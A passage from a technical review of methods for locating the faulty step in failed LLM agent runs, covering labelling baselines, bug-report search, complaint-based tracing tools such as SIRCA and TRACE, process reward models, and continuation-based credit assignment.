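On the shorter Who&When runs, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. The best published score that Naagarajan and Streif cite is 51.6%, a lift of about 36 points over that baseline, so that method must be using more than the position of the labels. On the longer runs, always naming the last step scores 12%, which is higher than the 8.8% in the original paper. None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agent logs kept a statistically significant lift after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

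The same check applies to scores for naming the responsible agent. On LongRCA, always choosing the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time. RCTA scores 51.1%, but the five earlier methods score 19.0–27.5%, below that baseline.

Where the labelled steps fall in a run also matters for methods that learn from them. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B as it processed each step. On the shorter Who&When runs, the classifier picked the labelled step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. Always choosing the first step would not explain so large a gap, but the classifier could still have learned subtler patterns in where the labelled steps fall.

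Such patterns may not hold in other runs. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, critical errors often come in the middle or later, after the agent has gathered information. In Wang, Feng and colleagues' failed research runs, first errors are most common near the beginning and the end. A program that had learned to favour the start of a log would do reasonably well on the sales run, where the error is a quarter of the way through, even if it had not detected that the file was for the wrong year.

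## Starting the search from the complaint

A complaint gives a program something to look for, such as a wrong year when the user writes "these are last year's numbers". Software developers used bug reports this way long before LLM agents existed. Their experience shows how much a complaint can help, but also that tests can easily exaggerate the benefit.

### Finding source files from bug reports

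A bug report is a user's complaint about a program, and a developer has to work out from it which source files to change. *Where Should the Bugs Be Fixed?* (Zhou, Zhang and Lo, 2012) treats this as a search problem. Their tool, BugLocator, uses the text of the report as a query and ranks the project's files by how well they match it. In their example, a user of the programming environment Eclipse reports that a "pinned" console doesn't stay on top. The report shares words such as "pin", "console" and "display" with a file called ConsoleView.java.

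Rare words count for more than common ones. The weight of a word in a file is

(1 + log f) × log(N / n),

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the file, N is the number of files and n is the number of files that contain the word. A word found in 50 of Eclipse's 12,863 files gets almost six times the weight of one found in 5,000, if both occur equally often in the file being ranked. BugLocator also favours large files, which tend to contain more bugs, and files that developers changed to fix similar bugs in the past.

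BugLocator ranked a correct file first for 29.1% of 3,075 Eclipse bugs and in the top ten for 62.6%. Basic word matching ranked a correct file first for only 6.9%. The record of past bugs helped most when a report shared few words with the faulty file. One such file ranked 2,527th on its text alone, but seventh once BugLocator considered three similar bugs that developers had fixed in that file. A company whose agent serves many users could keep a similar record. If earlier complaints about "last year's numbers" came from a badly chosen file, the step that chooses the file should get a higher prior probability of being at fault in the next run.

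Scores like BugLocator's partly reflect bug reports that already name the faulty files and so need no search. Kochhar, Tian and Lo (2014), in *Potential Biases in Bug Localization*, examined 1,191 bug reports from three Java projects. A third of the reports named every file that developers later changed, and 45.8% named none. The researchers ranked the files by word matching and measured mean average precision, which is 1 if the faulty files always come first and falls towards 0 as they move down the list. Depending on the project, it was 0.53–0.62 for reports that named every faulty file and 0.19–0.25 for reports that named none.

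A later survey, *When Deep Learning Meets Information Retrieval-based Bug Localization* (2025), found only six studies that corrected for this by explicitly leaving out reports that already named the faulty code.

Many of the reports aren't about bugs. Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, used an LLM to classify more than 55,000 reports in five benchmarks. On average, about 35% of the supposed bug reports in each benchmark were something else, such as a request for an improvement or a note about a misspelled name. Removing them from one benchmark lowered the scores of six search methods by 5–22%, whereas Kochhar and colleagues had found that such reports made little difference. A benchmark of complaints about agents would need the same cleaning, because many complaints ask for something new rather than describe a fault.

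Newer programs are much better at finding the file. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (2025) reports that LocAgent, an LLM-based program, gets its first choice of file right for more than 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. But models seem to rely heavily on file names. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.3% on the same collection with the original file paths and 42.0% after the researchers changed the paths it was shown. Finding the faulty code is also still a common obstacle. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 bugs that leading systems consistently failed to fix even though the models had already seen the fixes. For 16 of them, the systems failed to locate the faulty code.

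Tests of complaint-based search in agent runs should report separate scores for complaints that name a file, a value or an action and for complaints that don't. "You opened the wrong file" lets the program narrow its search to the steps that opened files, while "it went wrong after the search" could refer to any later step.

### How SIRCA traces a complaint

SIRCA, by Jiang and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to start from a complaint about an agent's run. It relies on an LLM for judgments and on fixed rules for most of the calculations. The paper illustrates it with this run:

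| Step | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent assumes that a parameter is 40 without checking the configuration | Origin |
| 12 | It continues the calculation with 40 | Propagation |
| 15 | It reports that the network connection is working | Irrelevant |
| 20 | It presents an incorrect result | Manifestation |
| 21 | The user asks: "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?" | Complaint |

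SIRCA first has a model pick out the user messages that point to an error. From each one, the model extracts the issue (a wrong parameter), the wrong content (40) and the expected content (42), and lists the steps that showed the error (step 20). A program then checks that the quoted words occur in the log, to rule out made-up complaints.

The next task is to find earlier steps that may have caused the error. The steps that showed it automatically become candidates. SIRCA ranks the other steps before the complaint by

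word overlap + min(0.75, 0.2 × shared numbers) + min(0.75, 0.25 × shared files and tools).

The first two terms compare each step with the complaint, and the third compares each step with the steps that showed the error. SIRCA keeps up to eight candidates from this ranking. A model then adds others from the early, middle and late parts of the run, in case the cause shares no words or numbers with the complaint.

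A model assigns each candidate step a role. Besides the four roles in the table, a step can be a repaired error or supporting context. The model can also propose a missing action, such as checking which year a file covers. Dependency tracing can miss such omissions.

SIRCA then draws a graph of how the error passed from step to step and on to the complaint. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, and the strength of a path is the geometric mean of its weights. The mean keeps a long chain from counting against an early step. Ten links of 0.8 have a strength of 0.8, whereas multiplying them would give 0.11. Leaving aside some limits and corrections, the score for each step is

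responsibility = a × (1 − h) × P,

where a is how far the step introduces the error, h is how far it inherits the error from earlier steps, and P is the strength of the best path to the complaint.

Suppose the model gives step 5 an a of 0.9 and an h of 0, and the three links from there to the complaint have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The path strength is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9)^(1/3), or about 0.87, so the responsibility is 0.9 × 0.87, or about 0.78. Step 12 is closer to the complaint, but it only reused the number. If its a is 0.2 and its h is 0.9, then a × (1 − h) is 0.02, which SIRCA raises to a minimum of 0.05. With a path strength of 0.85, its responsibility is about 0.04.

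Finally, SIRCA tests possible repairs without rerunning the agent. A model reviews up to five of the highest-scoring candidates and proposes up to four repairs, such as reading the parameter from the configuration at step 5. The program deletes the repaired steps from the graph and calculates how much of the total path strength this removes. A repair, or a combination of up to three, qualifies if it removes at least 80% of that strength and the model rates it at least 0.65 for how fully it would resolve the complaint.

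This test is only as reliable as the graph, which comes largely from the same model's judgments. It can show that a repair fits the model's account of the failure, but not that the agent would have succeeded with that repair. Testing that would require reruns like those Shen and colleagues did.

SIRCA suits complaints that contain both a wrong value and the right one, like the one about 42 and 40. The complaint "It went wrong after the search" contains neither. Its most distinctive word, "search", matches the searches at steps 6–10 and 20–22 better than the file opened at step 12, and SIRCA has no rule that turns "after" into a range of steps. The model could still add step 12 when it looks for further candidates, but the complaint's wording would have helped little.

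### What the telecom runs show

Jiang and colleagues tested SIRCA on 50 runs from telecom network operations, each with a user's complaint and one or more steps that annotators marked as causes. They compared it with an adapted version of all-at-once reading that used the same model. Three of the all-at-once figures below are calculated from the relative gains they report.

| | SIRCA | All-at-once |
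|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it found at least one true cause | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Share of the true causes that it found | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| Share of its named steps that were true causes | 19.6% | 23.2% |
| F1 | 23.3% | 21.3% |

SIRCA found more of the causes but also raised more false alarms. On average, about four in five of the steps it named in a run were not marked as causes. This is partly because, when several repairs qualify, SIRCA picks the one that covers more of the top candidates. A developer willing to check several steps may accept the false alarms, but in training they would mean penalising many sound steps.

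The advantage could easily be chance, because there were only 50 different runs. Each method made three attempts at every run, so 47.3% and 42.0% correspond to 71 and 63 successes out of 150. The choice of model made little difference. SIRCA found at least one cause in 40–50% of the runs with each of five models, and the more capable models did no better overall.

The paper doesn't compare the same runs with and without the complaint, so its results don't show how much the complaint contributed. The all-at-once version may also have received the complaint, since the user's message is part of the log. If it did, the table compares two ways of using a complaint.

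SIRCA's larger gains on Who&When don't settle the question either. It identified the exact step in 44.4% of the shorter runs, against 32.5% for the best of the other methods tested, and had a relative advantage of 13.5% on the longer ones. But these runs contain no complaints, so SIRCA generates a synthetic message from the information about the failure. For this benchmark, it also adds a stage in which a model rereads the run with the correct answer to the task included, and a rule that can change its choice from a late scrolling step to an earlier search. Any of these could account for the gains.

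The missing comparison would be easy to make because SIRCA can already generate a substitute message. Jiang and colleagues could apply SIRCA to the 50 telecom runs with the user's complaint, then again with a message stating only that the task failed. A third test, using a complaint from a different run, would show whether SIRCA depends on the complaint's content or only on having a complaint.

### When the fault is in the agent's instructions

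Sometimes the agent does nothing wrong at the step where the error enters. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system that looks for faults in the material a company gives its agent, including its standing instructions, knowledge base, tool descriptions and written procedures. The system reduces a user's complaint to the difference between what the user expected and what the agent produced. A model then reads the log backwards from the answer to find the earliest step that introduced this difference. Another model opens the relevant files to check the diagnosis and recommends a change, which a person reviews.

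In TRACE's worked example, a clerk asks an agent to check a $45,000 consulting invoice before payment. The agent follows a written procedure that requires extra review only above $50,000 and tells the clerk to use the standard process. The company had already lowered the limit to $25,000, and an internal audit faults the payment. The clerk complains that invoices above $25,000 now need approval from the procurement office. The log contains no error message because every tool call worked. TRACE locates the fault at step 2 of 7, where the agent read the outdated procedure, then finds the current policy and recommends updating the document.

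The agent had also seen two warnings. One database entry said that this supplier needed a procurement review, and another said that approval was still pending. It ignored both because the procedure didn't mention them, much as the sales agent ignored the December dates. TRACE gives these steps attribution scores of 0.08 and 0.10, compared with 0.85 for step 2. (The scores for all seven steps add up to 1.25, so they aren't shares of the blame.)

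If a developer used this diagnosis to train the agent not to repeat what it did at step 2, the agent would learn to distrust its procedures, most of which are presumably right. Updating the document corrects the mistake for every later user. Training the agent to notice the warnings might still be useful. Naming the step doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or followed a faulty instruction, so the program should record that too.

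Zhao, Misra and Pandey tested TRACE on 60 synthetic runs of 2 to 16 steps with planted faults. It identified the faulty step in 72.7% of them and recommended the right kind of change to the right file in 82%. The second figure can be higher because the model that opens the files often corrects a wrong diagnosis. For faults in the knowledge base, it chose correctly between updating an entry and adding a missing one 83% of the time, compared with 33% when it couldn't open the files.

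These results probably overstate how well TRACE would do with real complaints about long runs. On ten harder runs with 14 or 15 steps, it named the faulty step in only four. A model asked only whether the user was dissatisfied got every case right, which suggests that the synthetic complaints were unusually plain. Programs had great difficulty detecting dissatisfaction in the real ChatGPT conversations that Saito and colleagues studied.

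### When the complaint is wrong

SIRCA checks that the user wrote the words in a complaint, but it doesn't separately check that they are true. If the configuration really specified 40, SIRCA would still start looking for the origin of an error. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often a false complaint leads a program to blame a correct step in an agent's run. The closest evidence comes from physics problems.

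For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 numbered solutions by three AI models to 79 difficult physics questions. Physicists and AI models helped label the first false step in each solution, if it had one. The researchers then asked eight models, which they call monitors, to find that step with and without a reference answer. One of the eight had also written a third of the solutions.

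Even the physics experts often disagreed about which step was wrong. In a pilot, six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% when answers one step apart counted as agreement. The exact-step figure is close to the LongRCA students' 40.3%, although the physics solutions were far shorter than the agent runs. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat ideas that a model had tried and abandoned.

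A correct reference answer is rather like an accurate complaint about the final result. With one, the monitors identified the exact first false step in 37.9% of the flawed solutions, up from 26.1% without it. But they also more often picked a step that was too late, in 34.7% of cases instead of 20.9%. If the same happens with agents, a user who correctly says that the totals are wrong may help a program find step 12, but may also lead it to a later step, such as 26 or 40.

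To test the effect of false information, the researchers gave seven monitors 50 sound solutions along with a wrong answer labelled as known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged as flawed rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases (82.9%), the monitor placed the error in a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion.

That percentage shows that the monitors usually reported a specific fault in sound reasoning, when they could have reported only that the final answer didn't match. A developer who trained on such verdicts would be penalising correct work. The percentage is not evidence that false answers make monitors especially likely to pick a middle step. The flawed solutions typically had 10 to 12 steps, and if the sound ones were similar, a monitor that picked a step at random would avoid the last one about 90% of the time.

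False reassurance also made the monitors miss errors. For 82 flawed solutions, the researchers labelled each solution's own wrong answer as correct. The monitors then flagged 66 percentage points fewer of them than with the true answer, and 39 points fewer than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact first false step without a reference answer. The false confirmation made it accept the solution in 98 of those cases. Even Fable 5, the best monitor without a reference answer, flagged 83% of the flawed solutions in that condition but only 19% after the false confirmation. For an agent, the equivalent is a user who approves an incorrect report.

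This is only an analogy for mistaken complaints, which could harm an agent less or more. The monitors were told that the reference answer was known to be correct, whereas a developer can warn a model that the user may be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found that describing true answers as unverified weakened their effect, but they didn't test this with false answers. The monitors also saw only the written reasoning, while a program investigating the sales run can open the file and check the year. But the monitors could report that they found no error. Failure attribution programs usually have to name a step, so they may blame a sound one even when they give the complaint little weight.

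A direct test would attach false complaints to successful runs and count how often a program marks a step as faulty. It should also include failed runs with complaints about the wrong part, such as the exchange rates in the sales report. Until someone does this, a program should check the complaint's claims before it looks for a cause. It can compare "42" with the configuration, or "last year's numbers" with the dates in the file. The lead agent in Luthra and colleagues' laboratory did something similar when the scientist wrongly said that no data had been collected.

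### Asking the user

Some complaints contain too little detail to check. *SHIELDA* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells a music-tutoring agent "this is too slow", which could refer to the playback speed, the pace of learning or the timing of a segment. In *Where Should We Fix This Bug?*, Kim, Tao and colleagues (2013) had their program first assess whether a bug report contained enough information. If it didn't, the program suggested no files. An agent can also ask the user for more detail.

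In the sales run, the earlier calculation gave step 12 a probability of 0.48 for a user who watched the run. The obvious question to ask this user is whether they mean the search for the sales file or the search for exchange rates. Suppose they answer "the first search". Nobody would say this if the fault were the currency conversion at step 23. Suppose also that the user would be half as likely to say it if the fault were the overlooked dates or the table as they would be if it were the wrong file.

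| Step | Probability before | Relative likelihood of the answer | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 23 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.58, so the probability of step 12 rises to 0.48/0.58, or about 0.83. The user might also have said "the second search", which would have made step 23 the most likely. If the user would say "the first search" 80% of the time when step 12 is at fault, and otherwise "the second search", the question provides about 0.46 bits on average, compared with 0.36 from the original complaint.

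Asking the user helps less when the program can find the answer itself. If it has already checked the arithmetic at step 23 and found it correct, step 12 starts at 0.71 and the same answer raises it only to 0.83. The program should therefore do its own checks first. A user who saw only the finished report can't know which search mattered and could only guess. It would be better to ask what looks wrong in the report, which might prompt the remark about last year's numbers.

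The wording of the question also matters. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for an amount from a company's accounts, and the table covers both 2018 and 2019. One model replies, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. Another model asks which period the user means, is told 2019, and answers correctly. *ClarEval* (2026) lists such generic questions among the main failures of coding agents given ambiguous instructions, along with inventing requirements and silently assuming a meaning.

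Some coding agents can already pause to offer the user options, as one did in a session that Baumann and colleagues collected. The same format would work for a complaint, with one option for each search and a "not sure" option for people who might otherwise guess.

When an agent asks the user a question, a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents using a computer asked simulated users 609 questions. Only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. About 9% of the answers conflicted with the task, and attempts with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when it worked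 from the original request without asking.

These studies are about unclear requests. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) comes a little closer to complaints, because its simulated users can reject an answer and send a one-sentence correction. But the correction only clarifies the original question and doesn't identify where the agent went wrong. There seems to be no published study of asking people to clarify a complaint about a finished run.

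Such questions may be harder to answer than questions about a request, because the user has to remember what the agent did. An agent could make this easier by showing the relevant steps with the question. A user who sees which file the agent opened at step 12 may recognise the mistake at once, even if they missed it during the run.

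## Process supervision and where step-level verdicts come from

Asking the user helps only if the user has noticed a problem. Process supervision doesn't need a complaint, because every step gets a verdict. In the sales run, step 12 could have a verdict before anybody opened the report. But it is hard to get 48 verdicts per run that are good enough to train on.

### From maths problems to agents

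Researchers first worked out the idea on mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on final answers alone could produce correct answers with less labelling. To get correct reasoning as well, they needed feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it. They recommend outcome feedback where there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate the result, and process feedback elsewhere. The sales report can't be evaluated that way, so their rule favours process feedback for it.

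Their annotators looked for the first "significant error". *AutoPRM* (2024) defines this as a step whose reasoning is incorrect, or after which the correct solution cannot be reached unless someone revises that step. Once that paper's own annotators found the step, they marked earlier steps correct and later ones incorrect. In the sales run, this rule would mark the sound currency conversion at step 23 incorrect because it came after the wrong file.

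For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stop at the first mistake. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Stopping early keeps sound later steps from getting bad labels. But *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that datasets of this kind end at the first error, so a model trained on them gets no examples of an agent repairing a mistake, or of one overlooking the evidence, as at step 26.

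OpenAI's summary of its research, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, calls the resulting model much more reliable than one trained on outcomes, but says it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. The approach has needed substantial changes for agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that human labels for every step of a long run cost too much, and that reward models trained for one kind of task often fail on another. Recent methods therefore get most of their verdicts from fresh runs of the agent and from other models.

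| Source of the verdict | What a bad verdict means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | A reader thinks the step is wrong | Expensive, and readers disagree |
| Continuations | The agent succeeds less often after the step than before it | Needs replay and an automatic test of the result |
| Model judges | A model thinks the step is wrong | The same mistake can recur in every run |

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check of each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) automatically translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labels the step correct if Lean accepts it. These labels still contain errors. Lean rejected one mathematically sound step because the translation named a known result in a form that the installed library didn't accept.

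The definition of an error matters as much here as it does for agents. The *LeanPRM* labels mark the first step without a justification, whereas the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training went on, the model flagged a step before the benchmark's reference step more often, rising from 158 times to 236 and then 379. The researchers suspect that the difference in definitions explains most of the increase, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the model was learning its training labels better while looking worse on the benchmark.

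### Counting successes from each step

Continuations need no definition of an error, only a test of the final result. If the agent succeeds in S out of K continuations from the end of step *t*, the estimated prefix value is

V̂(h_t) = S / K, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / K),

where *p* is the true chance of success. Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of 8 continuations from the end of step 12. The estimate is 0.375 and its standard error is about 0.16, so the true value of 0.30 is well within the error.

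Blaming a step takes two such estimates, one from before it and one from after it. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give the variance of the difference as

[p_before(1 − p_before) + p_after(1 − p_after)] / K.

At step 12 the chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.30, so the variance of the estimated drop is (0.16 + 0.21)/K. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. The last column below assumes that every continuation runs to step 48.

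| Continuations per step | Standard error of the drop at step 12 | Agent steps needed to test the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 | 9,024 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 36,096 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 144,384 |

Even the option that needs the fewest steps takes 188 times as many as the original run. It would probably detect the drop of 0.50 at step 12, but not the drop of 0.05 at step 40.

Researchers usually turn these estimates into labels to train a model on them. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a step gets a positive label if its score is high enough relative to the previous step's score. The first step, or any step that follows a score of zero, needs a score of at least 0.5.

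With few continuations, a rule like this produces many false labels. The currency conversion at step 23 leaves the chance of success at 0.30. If a positive label requires at least 80% of the previous score, and each score comes from eight continuations, the conversion gets a negative label about 43% of the time by chance. Scores are less noisy when the chance of success is close to 0 or 1, which may be why real labels seem more accurate than this example suggests. When people reviewed 450 step labels for the test-generation study, they corrected 46, or 10.2%. They may have missed some errors because they could see the existing labels.

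A continuation can also succeed despite a bad step, or fail because of a later one. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) raises this objection to continuation labels, which infer a step's quality from the outcome. It proposes using a logic-checking program to build faulty reasoning chains whose first error is at a known position. This gives clean labels, but in agent runs, planted errors have so far been easier to find than natural ones.

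### From scores to a location

Once developers have labels, they train a process reward model to predict the label of the latest step from the task and the steps so far. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* describes a version in which a step's score is the probability that it contains no error, and a solution's score is the product of its step scores.

Multiplying step scores together suits short solutions better than agent runs. A 48-step run in which every step scores 0.98 gets an overall score of 0.38. A five-step run with four scores of 0.98 and one of 0.50 gets a higher score, 0.46, even though one of its steps is as likely to be wrong as right.

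Like the step-by-step search, a model that sees only the steps so far has to score step 12 before the December dates appear.

How a developer should read a location from the scores depends on what they estimate:

| What the score estimates | Where to look | Sales run, with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the step is correct | The first low score | 12 |
| The chance of success after the step | The steepest fall | 12 |
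| The step's own contribution | The lowest score | 12 |

Mixing up these rules leads a developer to the wrong step. The chance of success is lowest from step 40 onwards, so looking for the lowest value instead of the steepest fall would put the blame on the table or something after it.

Oh and colleagues avoid training a process reward model at all. They use two versions of a language model that already exist, one from before reinforcement learning, called the reference, and one from after it. Since training makes rewarded actions more probable, the change in an action's probability should indicate how good it is. Their score, the progress advantage, is

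A(s, a) = β · log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)],

where *s* is everything so far, *a* is the next token, π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference, and β is a constant that reflects how strongly training held the model close to the reference. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference gave it 0.4, the logarithm is −0.69. The developer then combines the token scores into one score per step, for example by averaging them.

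Oh and colleagues prove that if training has found the best possible policy for its objective, this score equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the model's average choice. They concede that outsiders can hardly check whether a released model meets that condition. The score can also reproduce errors learned in training. An agent that learned to open the top search result, because that usually works, might give step 12 a good score.

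The method did well at choosing the best of eight attempts. Averaged over four agent benchmarks, the attempts it chose succeeded 38.8% of the time with Gemma4-4B and 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for a random choice and 33.6% and 54.9% for the best of three trained reward models. The method's figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best of 25 ways to combine the token scores for each setting. With one fixed combination, its average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, which was still the best.

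For failure attribution, the researchers scored each step of the 184 failed Who&When runs and named the step with the lowest score. Each score is a step's contribution to a running total, so this is also where the total falls most steeply. On the longer runs, the method came close to AgenTracer, a model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. But they cut off the beginning of any log longer than 16,384 tokens. Decisive errors tend to come early, so in some long runs the cut may have removed the step the method had to find.

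### Searching for the step that ends the agent's chances

Continuations are cheaper if they test only some of the steps. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, look for the first irrecoverable step, which is the point of no return with a threshold of zero. In a preliminary experiment, correcting this step rescued more failed runs than correcting a random error did. Their method, Error-Localized Policy Optimization (ELPO), finds it by binary search:

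1. Take a failed run and restart the agent from the middle step, between one and three times.
2. If any continuation succeeds, the run was still recoverable there, so search the later half.
3. If all of them fail, search the earlier half.
4. Repeat until one step is left.

The binary search in the previous sections relied on a model's opinion at each stage, whereas ELPO tests whether the agent can still succeed. It allows at most 16 attempts per task, including the original ones.

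With so few continuations, the search can easily go wrong. In the sales run it would start at step 24, where the agent still has a 30% chance of succeeding. Three continuations from there all fail 34% of the time, and the search then discards everything after step 24. With three continuations at every stage, it would return step 26 in about 23% of searches, step 12 in about 11%, and a harmless step in most of the others. It would also need 15 to 18 continuations, more than the budget allows once the original attempts are included.

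Liang and colleagues tested the search on much shorter runs. On failed attempts at problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it matched a more thorough recoverability test 66.8% of the time. Choosing the step after which the model was least certain matched 47.4% of the time. Choosing at random matched 32.6% of the time, which implies that there were only about three steps to choose from.

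ELPO then gives each step credit based partly on the final result and partly on how the branches from the same point compare. It can also penalise steps more strongly from the located step to the end of the run. If the search correctly identified step 12, the stronger penalty would also apply to the conversion at step 23, which was sound, so better localisation doesn't automatically protect later steps from undue penalties.

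ELPO improves only slightly on DemyAgent, the best earlier method. Over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7% when trained with ELPO, 59.4% with DemyAgent and 51.2% with GRPO. With a newer four-billion-parameter model, ELPO averaged 72.6% and DemyAgent 71.9%. Removing the search lowered the larger model's score by 2.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.0 on AIME 2025, so locating the step seems to help. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. It lists some limitations: rare successes can mislead the search, most of its tools were deterministic, and a single critical step may not describe failures that build up gradually.

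### Letting a judge choose and the agent decide

Jung and colleagues use a model judge to choose where to test, but don't rely on its opinion of the steps' quality. Their method, PROVER, starts from eight attempts at one task, of which one to three succeeded. The judge reads a successful run, looks through the failed ones for a difficulty they share, and selects up to four consecutive turns in which the successful run avoided it. The agent then makes eight continuations from just before these turns and eight from just after.

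If the agent succeeds more often when it continues from the end of the segment than from the start, PROVER adds the difference in success rate to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. Otherwise, the advantage stays the same. In a successful version of the sales run, the judge might pick the steps where the agent compared the dates in the two files. If the agent succeeded in 3 of 8 continuations from before the comparison and 7 of 8 from after it, each token it wrote in those steps would get a bonus of 0.5.

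The researchers trained two small models on household tasks in a text simulator, shopping on a simulated website, and questions that require searching. The table shows average success across the three types of task. The score for random segments is calculated from the separate results.

| How the method assigns credit | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
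| A judge scores the actions directly (CriticSearch) | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| Continuations between fixed segments (SPO-chain) | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| Continuations around a random segment | – | 59.7% |
| Continuations around a segment the judge picks (PROVER) | 59.4% | 64.4% |

PROVER gained 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points over GRPO, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 9.91% and 7.12%. Neither extra attempts without the tests nor tests placed at random helped, so much of the gain must come from choosing a good place to test. On the search questions, only 19.5% of the random segments had a positive measured effect, compared with 58.5–72.4% of those the judges picked. Using the larger GPT-5.4 as the judge led to lower scores than using GPT-5.4-mini on all three tasks.

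The margins Jung and colleagues report come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Chance also affects individual segments. If the true chance of success is 30% both before and after a useless segment, the agent still does better from the later point about 39% of the time. PROVER rewards these lucky results but doesn't penalize the unlucky ones, so useless segments get a small bonus on average, as the researchers acknowledge. In this example the bonus would be about 0.09, which is small compared with the 0.75 advantage a successful attempt gets when two of eight succeed.

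Testing so selectively also limits the extra computation. With the larger model, PROVER generated 2.4–16.8% more text than GRPO. Each training update took 3.73 minutes instead of 3.39 on the household tasks, and 2.25 minutes instead of 1.39 on the search questions.

PROVER only adds credit to successful runs, so it can't penalise choosing the wrong file in a failed one. It also needs at least one successful run of the same task for the judge to study, which a single failed report doesn't provide.

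### When an agent can't go back

All these tests assume that the agent can return to an earlier step. Zhang's survey of credit assignment distinguishes three ways to do this: giving the model the earlier text again, restoring the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside world, such as the files and databases the agent was using. Giving the model the earlier text doesn't undo a change to the sales database. Even without such changes, two supposedly identical restarts may differ, so Zhang recommends repeating them to measure the noise.

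When an action is irreversible, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, a developer can sometimes use a simulated mail server or file store, but must then assume that it responds as the real one would.

Reading the log more carefully can't always make up for this. Zhang constructs a case in which every recorded run succeeds and a hidden condition determines which of two actions the agent takes. The logs would look the same whether one of the actions raises the average chance of success by half or lowers it by half, so no judge, however capable, could tell from them whether that action helps or hurts. Zhang therefore treats the scores of judges and process reward models as proxies until someone has checked them against continuations of the run or controlled changes to it.

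Step-level verdicts can also miss steps that are correct but useless. Suppose the sales agent looked up last year's press release and read it accurately. A human labeller would find no error, and continuations from that step would succeed as often as before unless the lookup used up steps the agent needed. Training on either verdict would do little to discourage useless lookups.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Level Reward Assignment via Credit Estimation for Long-Horizon Agents*, measure usefulness directly for questions with a known answer. After each tool call, an unchanging copy of the original model estimates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found. If d_k is the remaining gap after *k* calls, measured on a logarithmic scale, the next call earns

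log(d_k / d_{k+1}).

Halving the gap earns a credit of log 2 (about 0.69), and reading an irrelevant press release earns about zero. A useful search earns credit even if the run fails later. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't earn more by making unnecessary calls. In practice, Tao and colleagues spread the credit over several calls, because a search may only list links, and the agent doesn't see the evidence until it opens one.

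With this method, the success rate on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, rose from 7.2% to 35.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 8.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Both baselines are the untrained models, so these gains include everything reinforcement learning contributed, not just the effect of assigning credit to individual calls. The method also needs the correct answer in advance, which nobody has for a new sales report.

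### Using a complaint to choose the steps to test

A complaint could partly replace the judge in PROVER by indicating where continuations are worth running. ELPO and PROVER don't use complaints, and there seems to be no published test of the combination.

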